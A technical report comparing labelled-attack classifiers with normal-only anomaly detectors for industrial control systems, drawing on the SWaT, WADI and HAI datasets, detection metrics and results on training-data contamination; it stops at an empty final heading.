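# Unsupervised and labelled-attack detectors for safety-critical systems: how each copes with attacks it was not trained on

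## Control systems, attacks and the two kinds of detector

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers measure and control, such as a water plant, a power grid or a car. An attacker who breaks into the computers can disturb the process, for example by overfilling a tank or tripping a generator. Operators therefore install detectors, which are programs that monitor the system's measurements and messages and raise an alarm at signs of an attack.

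Engineers train such detectors in two main ways. An attack classifier learns from recordings with each moment labelled "normal" or "attack". A normal-only detector learns from recordings of ordinary operation and flags whatever departs from them. The two differ most on kinds of attack that nobody has recorded yet, because a classifier needs examples of an attack to learn from and a normal-only detector does not. However, a normal-only detector cannot tell harmless oddities from harmful ones, so it tends to raise more false alarms.

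### The control loop

Most automatic control uses a loop with three parts, described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command and changes the process, which the sensor then measures again. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs one program repeatedly. Industry calls this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office information technology (IT).

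Suppose, for example, that a water tank has one level sensor and one pump. When the reported level falls to 40 cm, the controller starts the pump, and the water rises 1 cm a minute. At 80 cm it stops the pump, and the water falls 1 cm a minute as customers draw it off. A full cycle takes 80 minutes, and on a normal day the readings trace an even sawtooth between 40 and 80 cm. The controller acts only on the reported level because it has no access to the true one.

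### Why operators add monitoring from outside

Operators often can't protect the loop by adding encryption and passwords to the controller. NIST notes that OT equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. Many older devices lack encryption, error logging and password protection, and don't have the spare computing power to add them. Even a routine software update needs thorough testing by both the vendor and the operator, and the operator must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead because the process runs continuously. A plant that installs another company's security software without the vendor's approval can lose its service support.

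A monitor avoids most of these difficulties because it only reads network traffic. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) points out that this requires no costly change to the devices, and that industrial traffic is unusually well suited to monitoring. Sensors send readings at fixed intervals, so normal behaviour is easier to model than in an office, where traffic depends on what people are doing. This regularity is a limited defence, however, because an intruder can send only messages that also occur in legitimate operation and time them so that the process drifts into an unsafe state.

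Some detectors read network packets, others read process values such as tank levels and pump states, and a few combine the two, according to the survey *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Umer and Jilani, 2022). Engineers can also write the rules of normal operation by hand from design documents, but the documents may be wrong. In one water plant that the survey covers, the vendor's specification and the PLC's program both put a tank's upper limit at 1,100 litres, while the recorded data showed a limit of 900 in practice. A rule taken from the specification would have let an attacker exceed the practical limit by up to 200 litres undetected. This is a reason to learn normal behaviour from data, provided the data are representative.

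### Attacks in 2026

Attacks on control systems have a long history and vary widely. The incidents Umer and Jilani list include the sabotage of uranium centrifuges in Iran, which came to light in 2010; blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016; and a sewage spill caused by a former employee of an Australian water service.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published in August 2026 by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, warns of a newer method in which attackers use AI to write scripts against a common family of controllers. The attackers first search internet scanning services for controllers that are exposed online and either run outdated software or have weak protection. They then run the scripts, which are built on a freely available automation library, pass for ordinary monitoring tools, and can read and write a controller's memory, configuration and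 program. The targets include energy, water, chemical and food plants. The agencies judge that the attackers are doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption.

They also warn that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed for a working attack and helps attackers adapt to defences. If so, a collection of labelled attacks will go out of date faster than it used to. The advisory supports the direction of this change, but it contains no counts from which to estimate the size.

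The advice to operators draws on both ways of detecting an attack. Some of it concerns known traces, such as the automation library appearing on a computart where no engineer has approved it. An attacker who switches to another library leaves no such trace. Other advice is to establish a baseline of legitimate behaviour and alert on deviations, such as a connection from an unfamiliar machine or a configuration change with no matching work order. This could catch a tool that nobody has seen before, provided the plant keeps good records of its work orders. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that operators should remove the attacker's path to the controller before turning to detection. That order seems right, and the agencies also tell operators to take their controllers off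 the internet, but this does not help against an intruder who is already inside.

SANS (2026), a company that trains and certifies security staff, presented its yearly survey of industrial organisations on 10 November. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) gives the main figures. Of 696 respondents, 34% had confirmed an incident in their control systems within the past 12 months, up from 22% a year earlier. Of the incidents, 72% involved downtime. Respondents found 41% of the incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. Dedicated operational technology (OT) detection platforms found 38% of the incidents, IT perimeter tools found 31%, and human operators noticed 20%. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the share of incidents that affected safety rose from 8% to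 13%.

The 2025 edition, also by Christopher, drew on 330 respondents, so part of the jump may come from a change in who answered. Seven vendors sponsored the 2026 survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools. The most common incidents were ransomware and the compromise of login credentials shared by office and plant systems, at 31% each. The survey is good evidence that intruders reach control systems, but weak evidence of how often they falsify sensor readings. The 38% figure cannot be used to compare classifiers with normal-only detectors, because it combines all products described as OT detection platforms and leaves out incidents that nobody found.

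### Three attacks on the tank

False readings are nonetheless among the incidents NIST tells operators to consider. An intruder may send them to hide an unauthorised change or to provoke staff into a harmful action. Suppose someone can alter the tank's level reading on its way from the sensor to the controller.

- **Attack A** reports a level of 120 cm. Since the reading is far above 80, the controller keeps the pump off. A tank that held 60 cm of water is empty an hour later.
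- **Attack B** freezes the reading at 60 cm while the pump runs. The reading never reaches 80, so the pump never stops. If the true level was 60 when the freeze began, it passes 80 after 20 minutes and goes on rising.
- **Attack C** adds a slow false drift of 0.1 cm a minute. With the pump on, the reading climbs 1.1 cm a minute instead of 1, and with the pump off it falls 0.9. After 400 minutes it is 40 cm too high. The controller, which waits for a reading of 40 before it starts the pump, now waits until the tank is empty.

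Only attack A appears in the training data. It is also the easiest of the three to catch, because 120 cm is outside the tank's normal range, and an ordinary alarm limit in the plant's supervisory software would catch it without any learning. The levels reported in attacks B and C all occur every day. Attack B is abnormal in the relation between the level and the pump, and attack C in how fast the readings change. A detector of either kind can miss both attacks if it judges each level reading by itself.

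### Labelled attacks, normal data and unsorted data

What a detector can learn depends on its training data, which are commonly arranged in one of three ways. An attack classifier uses supervised learning, in which it trains on both normal and attack data, with each sample labelled. For the tank, the training data would include many minutes of ordinary operation labelled "normal" and some minutes of 120 cm readings labelled "attack".

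A normal-only detector is trained on a recording of ordinary operation. It needs no attack samples, but someone must judge that nothing was wrong during the recording. A fully unsupervised detector doesn't need that judgement. It learns from an unsorted recording that may contain attacks, on the assumption that attacks are rare or look unlike everything else. If attack C were running for most of the recording, the detector would learn the drift as part of normal operation.

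Papers use "unsupervised" for both of these last arrangements, so a reader has to check which one the researchers used. Umer and Jilani's definition shows how easily the two can be confused. They write that an unsupervised approach needs no labelled data and relies "solely on the normal behavior" of the system, but anyone who knows that a recording contains only normal behaviour already has a label for all of it. Their survey classes one-class methods, many of which learn from normal data alone, as supervised learning, and it uses "semi-supervised" only for methods that combine a few labelled samples with many unlabelled ones. Elsewhere, "semi-supervised" can mean training on normal data alone.

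The term "anomaly detection" is no more reliable as a guide to how a detector was trained. Researchers often call a system an anomaly detector after training it on a random mix of normal and attack traffic. Kus and colleagues doubt that such a system learns more than the signatures of those particular attacks. Inspecting a trained model seldom shows what it has learned, so it is more useful to ask whether the training data contained any attack samples and, if none were included on purpose, whether anyone checked for them.

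The same authors distinguish new variations of an attack from entirely new types. On the tank, a false reading of 125 cm would be a variation of attack A, while attacks B and C are new types for a detector trained on A. In this report, "unknown attack" means one whose type was absent from the training data. Attack A reports a constant false level of 120 cm. Changing that one number to 60 cm while the pump runs produces attack B, which a detector that has learned to flag high readings may miss. Whether an attack counts as a variation or a new type therefore depends partly on how the dataset's creators defined their categories, and two studies that both report on "unknown attacks" may have set tests of very different difficulty.

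### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector watches the tank for 1,000 minutes, of which 100 fall under attack, and gives a verdict on each minute.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack minutes | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Normal minutes | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

Recall is the share of attack samples that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Some papers call it the detection rate or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of normal samples that the detector wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the alarms are therefore false despite the 5% false positive rate, because there are nine times as many normal samples as attack samples.

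The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even if a detector catches no attacks. The detector in the table scores 93.5%, but one that never raised an alarm would score 90%. Umer and Jilani observe that normal samples usually make up more than 90% of the data in this field, and that some studies report only accuracy.

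All these figures describe a detector at one setting. Most detectors compute a score for each observation and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In a normal-only detector, this is an anomaly score, which measures how far the observation departs from learned normal behaviour. Lowering the threshold increases both recall and false positives. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random attack sample scores higher than a random normal one. If three normal minutes score 1, 2 and 4 and two attack minutes score 3 and 5, the attack minute scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance would give 0.5. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but an operator has to run the detector at one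 threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that any threshold gives both acceptable recall and an acceptable false positive rate.

Counting by samples also doesn't show how late an alarm comes. An alarm in the fortieth minute of attack B counts as a true positive like any other, though the water has reached 100 cm by then. Umer and Jilani therefore want researchers to report how long detection takes and for what share of an attack the alarm stays on. They found few studies that did.

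Finally, one recall figure can cover several types of attack. Suppose that a detector was trained only on attack A, and that 80 of the 100 attack minutes in the table belong to A and 20 to attack B. If the detector caught every minute of A and none of B, its recall would be the 80% shown in the table. If the test contained only A, its recall would be 100%.

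## Collecting attack labels and normal recordings

Few plants have the labelled recordings of attacks that a classifier needs. A third of the industrial organisations in the 2026 SANS survey had confirmed an intrusion within a year, but an intrusion becomes training data only if the plant was storing its process values at the time, an investigator can say when the attack began and ended, and the owner is willing to share the recording. Many intrusions also leave nothing to label, because ransomware or a stolen password may never disturb the physical process.

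Umer and Jilani's list of incidents from 2001 to 2019 has 18 entries. These include a deliberate test on a generator, the accidental 2003 blackout in north-eastern America, and several ransomware outbreaks. The few that remain are attacks on very different processes.

Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* that a real facility could not supply accurate data, because its operators can only assume whether a disturbance was a fault or an attack. Staging attacks on a working plant would remove this doubt, but Wijaya, Aniche and Mathur (2020) rule it out in *Domain-Based Fuzzing for Supervised Learning of Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* for water plants and power grids, which cannot tolerate the disruption.

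Borrowing labels from another plant is risky. On the example tank, a reading of 120 cm means an attack, because the pump stops at 80 cm. On a taller tank that cycles between 100 and 200 cm, the same reading is normal, and a classifier trained on the smaller tank would raise a false alarm in every cycle. Umer and Jilani note that processes differ in components, size and function, and they list transfer between plants among the methods that researchers have yet to explore properly. Labels can also go out of date within one plant. *Unsupervised Learning Based Robust Multivariate Intrusion Detection System for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dutta, Mukhoty and Shukla, 2020) describes earlier work on a power grid whose critical points moved with the season, so a classifier would need new normal and attack labels for each set of conditions.

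### Attacks on purpose-built plants

Researchers therefore attack testbeds, which are small working plants where disruption is acceptable. Three testbeds supply the standard public datasets. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) and Water Distribution (WADI) belong to the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). HAI, from South Korea, joins a turbine, a boiler and a water treatment system through a simulator.

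| | SWaT (2015 recording) | WADI | HAI (2021 release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded variables | 51 | 123 | 78 |
| Normal operation | 7 days | 14 days | 11 days |
| Period with attacks | 4 days | 2 days | 5 days |
| Number of attacks | 36 or 41 | 15 | 50 |

SWaT purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages, each with its own controller. Goh and colleagues attacked it by intercepting network packets and replacing the sensor values before they reached the controllers. Of their 36 attacks, 26 altered a single sensor or actuator, four altered several within one stage, and six spanned more than one stage. The attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour. SUTD's own page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, gives the number of attacks as 41, so the share a detector is said to catch depends on which list the researchers used.

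SWaT and WADI contain far fewer distinct attacks than samples. SWaT has 946,722 samples, one for each second. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) used 54,621 attack samples from it, or about 15 hours. Because neighbouring seconds of one attack are nearly identical, SWaT offers at most a few dozen cases for testing how a detector handles new types of attack, and WADI offers 15.

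Automation and outsiders have supplied more attacks. In *HAI 1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues built a system that can manipulate every component of a control loop remotely and automatically. SUTD also holds exercises in which visitors attack SWaT while others try to detect the attacks, and its *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)* offers recordings from 2017 and 2019. Visitors' attacks are a useful addition because the dataset's builders did not choose them.

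### What the labels cost and where they go wrong

Goh and colleagues logged the start, end, target and false value of every attack, then used the log to label the data by hand. They call this straightforward, which is unsurprising because the people labelling the data had also launched the attacks. They don't report how long the labelling took or its error rate. It would presumably take much longer for an analyst who had to find unannounced attacks in a real plant's records. Collecting the attacks also took plant time. SWaT yielded about nine attacks a day and WADI seven or eight, and each of those days required a running plant and staff to attack it.

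Labels that follow the attack log are more precise about what the attacker did than about the state of the process. In one SWaT attack, the intruder shut a pump and held a tank's level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes. The tank's usual cycle remained disturbed over the next hour, and the readings settled nearly two hours later. The log-based labels nevertheless count all the data after the twelfth minute as normal. A classifier trained on these data receives contradictory examples, and an alarm during the recovery counts as a false positive even though the disturbance is real. Some attacks also took a while to have any effect, so the labels mark some normal behaviour as an attack.

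The published files have also needed corrections. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the university removed readings from periods when the plant was unstable, corrected the dates of the attacks and added a file with labels in December 2019. Turrin, Erba and colleagues (2020) found in *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets* that the corrected version had about 35% fewer rows. Two studies that report results on WADI may therefore have used rather different data.

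Even a small repair to a recording can introduce a pattern that resembles an attack. Dataset notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms report an 81-second gap in SWaT's attack recording, which the maintainers fill by repeating the last known state. The readings are therefore frozen for 81 seconds, as they are in attack B on the example tank.

### Which attack behaviours the datasets contain

An engineer cannot tell from the label "attack" alone what kinds of disturbance a classifier could have learned. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, measured the disturbances in all three datasets. They rescaled each sensor by its normal mean and standard deviation, cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 60 samples, and counted a window as an attack if at least half of its samples were labelled as one. In each window they computed five measures, each for every variable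 it applied to, and kept each measure's 95th percentile across variables. The table gives the median of these values for normal windows, then for attack windows.

| Behaviour | Measure within a window | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Slope of a fitted line, times how well it fits (R²) | 0.003 → 0.001 | 0.004 → 0.005 | 0.023 → 0.059 |
| Spike | Largest change between two samples | 0.216 → 0.032 | 0.116 → 0.140 | 1.732 → 2.150 |
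| Oscillation | Share of samples at which the change reverses direction | 0.363 → 0.454 | 0.119 → 0.119 | 0.644 → 0.631 |
| Repetition | Highest correlation of the signal with itself 5 to 30 samples earlier | 0.906 → 0.795 | 0.938 → 0.938 | 0.945 → 0.948 |
| Switching | Number of times an actuator changes state | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In SWaT, readings typically fluctuate less under attack. A frozen reading has no slope and no jumps, so attacks like B lower the first two measures. In HAI, the same two measures rise under attack. A classifier trained only on SWaT would therefore have many examples of attacks with unusually still readings, and might mistake the jumps typical of HAI's attacks for normal operation.

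WADI is harder to interpret. Kampourakis and colleagues describe its attacks as dominated by repetition, but WADI's normal windows have the same median of 0.938, so the repetition seems to come from the plant rather than the attacks.

The measures in the table may miss some attacks. Taking the 95th percentile across variables leaves out the most extreme ones, and most of SWaT's attacks altered a single sensor or actuator, so the measures may miss the altered reading and pick up only its effects elsewhere. For the same reason, an attacker could rapidly toggle one pump among dozens of variables and the switching measure could still be zero. Short windows can also hide slow changes. On the example tank, attack C makes the reported level rise by 1.1 cm a minute instead of 1, which would hardly change the drift measure in a one-minute window.

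Each attack window was also labelled with the name of its strongest behaviour. Two annotators, the paper's first and second authors, checked 60 windows by eye without seeing those names and agreed with the labels on 59 of them (98.3%). Few such figures for labelling accuracy exist in the field, but the annotators had designed the categories, and a plant's staff might agree with the labels less often.

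Finally, they trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, to name the behaviour as well as detect attacks. Its F1, averaged over the classes, fell from 85% to 38% on SWaT, from 85% to 43% on WADI and from 77% to 58% on HAI. As they point out, naming behaviours is a harder task with rough labels, so the fall does not prove that an ordinary attack classifier misses some behaviours. Testing that would require measuring recall separately for each behaviour.

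### Attacks made by altering the controller's program

If a plant has a good simulator, a computer can produce and label attacks without an analyst. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018), in *Learning from Mutants*, did this for SWaT using a technique from software testing. They made copies of the controllers' programs, called mutants, each with one small random change, such as replacing "and" with "or" or one constant with another.

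The example tank's control program stops the pump if the level is at least 80 cm. If a mutation replaces this condition with "false", the pump never stops and the water rises as in attack B. A mutation that replaces "at least 80" with "more than 80" changes almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues generated 700 mutants and ran them and the original programs from 20 starting states, for 30 simulated minutes each, logging the levels of five tanks. Each training example consisted of the five levels at one moment and again 250 milliseconds later. To label an example from a mutant, they ran the unaltered simulator from the same first state for 250 milliseconds. They labelled the example abnormal if the simulator reached different levels, and discarded it if the levels were the same, because the mutation had made no difference. This avoids the error in SWaT's own labels, which mark an attack even before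 it has affected anything.

Only 91 of the 700 mutants had any physical effect. A support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two classes, classified 99.3% of held-out normal examples and 82.8% of abnormal ones correctly. Overall accuracy depended heavily on the number of mutants. It was 63% with 300 mutants, 23 of them effective, and levelled off at about 90% from 500 mutants, 62 of them effective.

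The classifier had trained only on altered programs, but it detected all 15 of the SWaT network attacks that the researchers recreated in the simulator. In two of these, the false reading changed by only 1 mm a second, and the classifier detected the attack only after a valve or pump had responded. It also detected 32 of 40 new altered programs. Training on labelled attacks of one kind can therefore help a classifier detect another kind, at least when both have the same physical effect, such as a pump running at the wrong time.

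That result depends on Chen and colleagues' generous assumption that an attack on a level sensor deceives only the controller, while the detector still sees the true level. A monitor on the example tank can't see the true level, so during attack B it would receive a constant 60 cm instead of the rising level that the mutant produced. The simulator also models water flow but not chemistry, and a skilled attacker may choose changes that random mutation would rarely produce.

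The method is hard to move to a physical plant because the water flow can't be sped up. Running 700 mutants from 20 starting states for half an hour each would take up to 7,000 hours, or more than nine months, not counting the time to refill the tanks between runs.

For this reason, Wijaya and colleagues altered readings and commands instead of programs. They divided the level readings in SWaT's first stage into four ranges, the flow readings into three and the valve positions into two, which gives 24 combinations. A script imposed each combination for 30 seconds, then let the plant recover for 60. This produced 120 labelled attacks in three hours, more than ten times as many as were recorded in a day for the original SWaT dataset.

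The best classifier trained on these data flagged all 48 attack windows in the test, with one false alarm among 72 normal windows. But the 120 attacks were five rounds of the same 24 combinations, so the test contained few if any combinations that were new to the classifier. The researchers also recorded the normal data in May and the attacks in July, so a classifier could have scored well partly by telling the two days apart. The method makes labels easy to collect, but mostly for brief, abrupt attacks on a handful of components, and thirty seconds is too short for anything like attack C.

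### What a normal recording has to cover

Normal recordings are much easier to obtain than attack labels. Most plants already log sensor readings and actuator states on a server called a historian, and nobody has to design an attack. The work is in deciding which operating conditions count as normal and waiting until the plant has run under all of them.

SWaT illustrates both problems. The plant started with empty tanks and took five to six hours to reach its working state. One version of the normal recording also begins with half an hour in which staff drained a tank, and SUTD later published a version without that half hour. A detector trained without the draining will probably raise an alarm during the next maintenance. If the draining stays in, the detector learns that a tank's level can fall while the flow meters show no water moving, and an attack could look the same.

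Seven days of recording is also too short to capture rare events. Ozbek and colleagues removed seven SWaT variables that never changed during the recording. Five of the seven are backup pumps, according to Goh and colleagues' list of components. If a main pump failed and its backup took over, the plant would be working as designed, but a detector trained on SWaT would have had no example of this in its training data.

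Turrin and colleagues tested how closely one recording of normal operation resembles another. For each sensor, they compared the share of readings at or below each value in two recordings, and took the largest difference between the shares. A sensor could pass only if this difference was below 0.20. Suppose the example tank's operators lower the upper switching point from 80 to 70 cm. The share of readings at or below 70 cm rises from 75% to 100%, so the difference is 0.25 and the sensor fails even though there was no attack.

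Only 6 of SWaT's 25 sensors passed when the researchers compared the normal recording with the attack-free parts of the following days. A recording from 2017 matched the original on 2 of 25. In WADI, 69 of 84 sensors passed. The researchers also compared combinations of pump and valve settings. In SWaT, about 53% of the combinations in the later days had occurred in the normal recording, compared with about 83% in WADI. They counted each combination once, regardless of how long it lasted, so SWaT may have spent much less than 47% of the time in unfamiliar combinations. Still, a normal-only detector trained on SWaT's first week will encounter a good deal of unfamiliar but harmless behaviour in the second, even before the slower changes that come with wear and new settings.

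More recording is the obvious remedy, and SUTD ran both testbeds for 105 hours without attacks in December 2023. During that run, staff held one flow rate in WADI at zero to avoid triggering a faulty sensor. An engineer who pools recordings needs a note of every such workaround, or the detector will learn it as normal plant behaviour.

### When the normal recording contains attacks

A normal-only detector also depends on someone's claim that the training recording contains no attacks. That claim can be wrong because of mistakes in preparing the data. Ozbek and colleagues mention missing labels, attack times that do not line up with the sensor log, and careless merging of files. An intruder with access to the historian could also change the stored values.

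They contaminated the SWaT training data in three ways and measured the damage to 11 normal-only detectors. In random injection, they added randomly chosen attack samples and treated them as normal. In targeted injection, they added the attack samples closest to the average normal state. In the third method, they added noise to some of the normal samples and left the number of samples unchanged. The amounts were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training data. They set every threshold with clean, labelled data that included attacks, which a plant without attack labels could not do.

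The table shows each detector's F1 after clean training and its largest loss under any of the 12 combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What its anomaly score measures | F1, clean | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reproducing a sequence of 30 samples | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | How sparse the training data are nearby, compared with the neighbours' surroundings | 0.876 | 0.660 |
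| Angle-based (ABOD) | How much the directions to nearby training points vary | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reproducing a single sample | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal components (PCA) | Error after compression to the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
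| Histogram-based (HBOS) | Rarity of each variable's value, taken separately | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based (CBLOF) | Distance to large clusters of training data | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate the sample from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Distance from a trimmed centre, scaled by the data's spread | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Most of the detectors that did best on clean data also lost the most under injection. With just 1% random injection, F1 fell to about 0.40 for LOF, 0.34 for KNN, 0.31 for ABOD and 0.44 for the LSTM autoencoder. The plain autoencoder's F1 declined gradually, reaching 0.57 at 10%. Targeted injection often did less damage in small amounts, but at 10% it also severely degraded LOF, KNN and ABOD.

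So little contamination is enough to make KNN miss attacks because it flags a sample only when it is far from its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training data. One per cent of the training data here is about 2,800 attack samples, or nearly 80 for each of SWaT's 36 attacks. KNN trained on a random subset of 50,000 samples, which would still contain around 14 per attack. When the same attack appears in the test data, it probably has five close neighbours in that subset, so its anomaly score is low. PCA and the isolation forest summarise the whole training set, so a small group of odd samples has less influence.

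This calculation also suggests that the experiment is harsher than most accidental contamination would be. Random injection puts samples of nearly every attack into the training data, and for most of the detectors the test samples come from the same attacks, often within a second or two of the training samples. If a plant's operators overlooked one intrusion in their recordings, the detector would learn to accept that intrusion and perhaps similar ones, but it might still catch the rest.

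Contamination did not lower the isolation forest's score, but the detector missed 42% of attack samples even after clean training, against 14% for LOF. PCA looks like the better compromise. Assuming contamination causes the largest losses reported, LOF has the higher expected F1 only if the chance of such contamination is below about 10%. An engineer who is less than about 90% sure that the recording is free of it would do better with PCA, at least on SWaT. The ranking could differ at another plant, and Ozbek and colleagues did not tune all the detectors equally.

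The added noise hardly affected any detector, but it was mild, with a standard deviation equal to 15% of each variable's own. The authors warn against concluding that the detectors tolerate corrupted values in general. The result would not apply to a lasting bias in one sensor, because the errors would all point the same way and not average out.

Some detectors tolerate contamination by design. The one that Dutta and colleagues built splits the table of training data, M, into a regular part L, in which a few patterns explain all the variables, and a part S for isolated corruption:

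minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M

The first term favours few patterns in L, the second favours few non-zero entries in S, and λ sets the balance between them. The detector then measures each new observation's distance from the median of the regular data. Stray values affect a median less than a mean. For tank readings of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 120 cm, the median is 60 cm and the mean is 71.6 cm. The method assumes that corruption is sparse, so it suits a brief attack or a failing sensor, but not an attack like C that runs through most of the recording.

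## Training a classifier on labelled attacks

Once a plant has labelled recordings, training a classifier on them is fairly routine because free software does the fitting. The engineer's main decisions are which quantities to use as inputs and which attacks to include in the training data, and these largely determine which new attacks the classifier will detect.

### Features, labels and the loss

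A classifier receives each observation as a list of numbers called features. For a monitor of process values, these may be the sensor readings and pump states at one moment. For a monitor of network traffic, they may be the fields of a packet. Engineers can also compute features from several moments, such as the change in a tank's level over the last minute.

Each training observation also has a label y, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for normal operation. From the features x, the classifier computes a score p between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the observation is an attack. The usual measure of how badly the scores match the labels is the binary cross-entropy, which Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, write as follows for N observations:

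L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Only one of the loss's two terms is nonzero for any observation. An attack with score p contributes −log p, which is 0.01 for a score of 0.99, 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 4.6 for a score of 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore add heavily to the loss. Once a classifier separates the two classes with confidence, the loss is close to zero and further training changes the classifier very little.

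The operator sets a threshold on the score, often 0.5. The points where the score equals the threshold form the decision boundary. With two features the boundary is a line or curve, and with SWaT's 51 variables it is a surface in 51-dimensional space.

Attack samples make up about 6% of SWaT. Wilkie and colleagues warn that training on data with few attack samples biases a classifier towards the majority class. *Decision Trees*, in the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, recommends balancing the data before training, either by drawing equal numbers from each class or by giving the rare class more weight.

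### Forests, boosted trees and neural networks

A decision tree sorts observations through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with one threshold. The training algorithm tries different features and thresholds, keeps the test that best separates the classes, and repeats this within each resulting group. It stops splitting a group when the group contains only one class or too few samples. A new observation's score is the share of attacks among the training samples in the group it reaches.

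*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees by vote. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the data, and the feature for each split comes from a random subset. This randomness makes the trees err on different examples, so some of their errors cancel out.

Boosted trees also combine many trees, but the algorithm builds them one after another and fits each new tree to correct the remaining errors. If an attack sample has a score of 0.3 so far, the algorithm fits the next tree to the remaining gap of 0.7. scikit-learn recommends the method particularly for tabular data, which includes most process recordings.

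A neural classifier passes the features through layers of weighted sums. Between layers it applies a function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the last sum z into a score. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Some networks, such as the LSTM, take a sequence of observations as input and can learn timing without hand-made features.

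*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a pretrained model on tabular data, using 3,030 datasets in all, and found that none was consistently best. *TabArena* (2025) reports that boosted trees remain strong, that neural networks catch up when given more computing time and combined in ensembles, and that pretrained models do best on small datasets. The pretrained model in *OmniTabBench* was designed for up to 10,000 samples, about a hundredth of the number in SWaT. These benchmarks measure ordinary prediction, so they do not show which method copes best with a type of attack missing from training.

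### What an ideal classifier computes

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all these methods would aim at the same score. Suppose a share q of the training observations with features x are attacks. Their average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. Let π be the share of attacks in the whole training set, f_A(x) the density of attack data at x, and f_N(x) the density of normal data there. Bayes' rule then gives

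p(x) = π f_A(x) / [π f_A(x) + (1 − π) f_N(x)]

The odds p/(1 − p) are therefore a constant times the ratio f_A(x)/f_N(x). *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the same result for classifiers that separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Researchers often call it the "density ratio trick", according to *Beyond the training set* (2023). In the ideal case, balancing the data changes π and so multiplies all the odds by the same number, which moves the scores but keeps their order.

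For attacks like those in the training data, no other score achieves higher recall than this ratio at any given false positive rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem, for this result. A detector trained only on normal data, using the same features, can therefore do no better on these attacks than an ideal classifier.

The guarantee does not extend to unknown attacks, because f_A describes only the attacks in the training set. Suppose a pressure sensor reads around 10 bar in normal operation and around 14 bar under known attacks, and both sets of readings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 bar. With equal numbers of normal and attack readings, the odds of an attack at a reading of x bar are e^(4(x − 12)), so the boundary is at 12 bar. A false reading of 20 bar gets a score very close to 1. A false reading of 0 bar is just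 as far from normal operation, but its score is about 10⁻²¹. Both readings are extremely unlikely under either curve, but the classifier only compares the two likelihoods with each other.

In regions with no training data of either class, both densities are zero and the formula is undefined. The classifier's output there does not affect the loss, so that output depends on how the particular method extrapolates.

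Bitterwolf and colleagues also show that the classifier would not depend on known attacks if its attack examples were spread evenly over all possible inputs. In that case, f_A would be the same everywhere, and the score would depend only on how rare x is in normal operation. A detector that estimates the density of normal data therefore ranks observations exactly as an ideal classifier trained against uniform noise would, but it uses nothing known about real attacks.

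### The tank example

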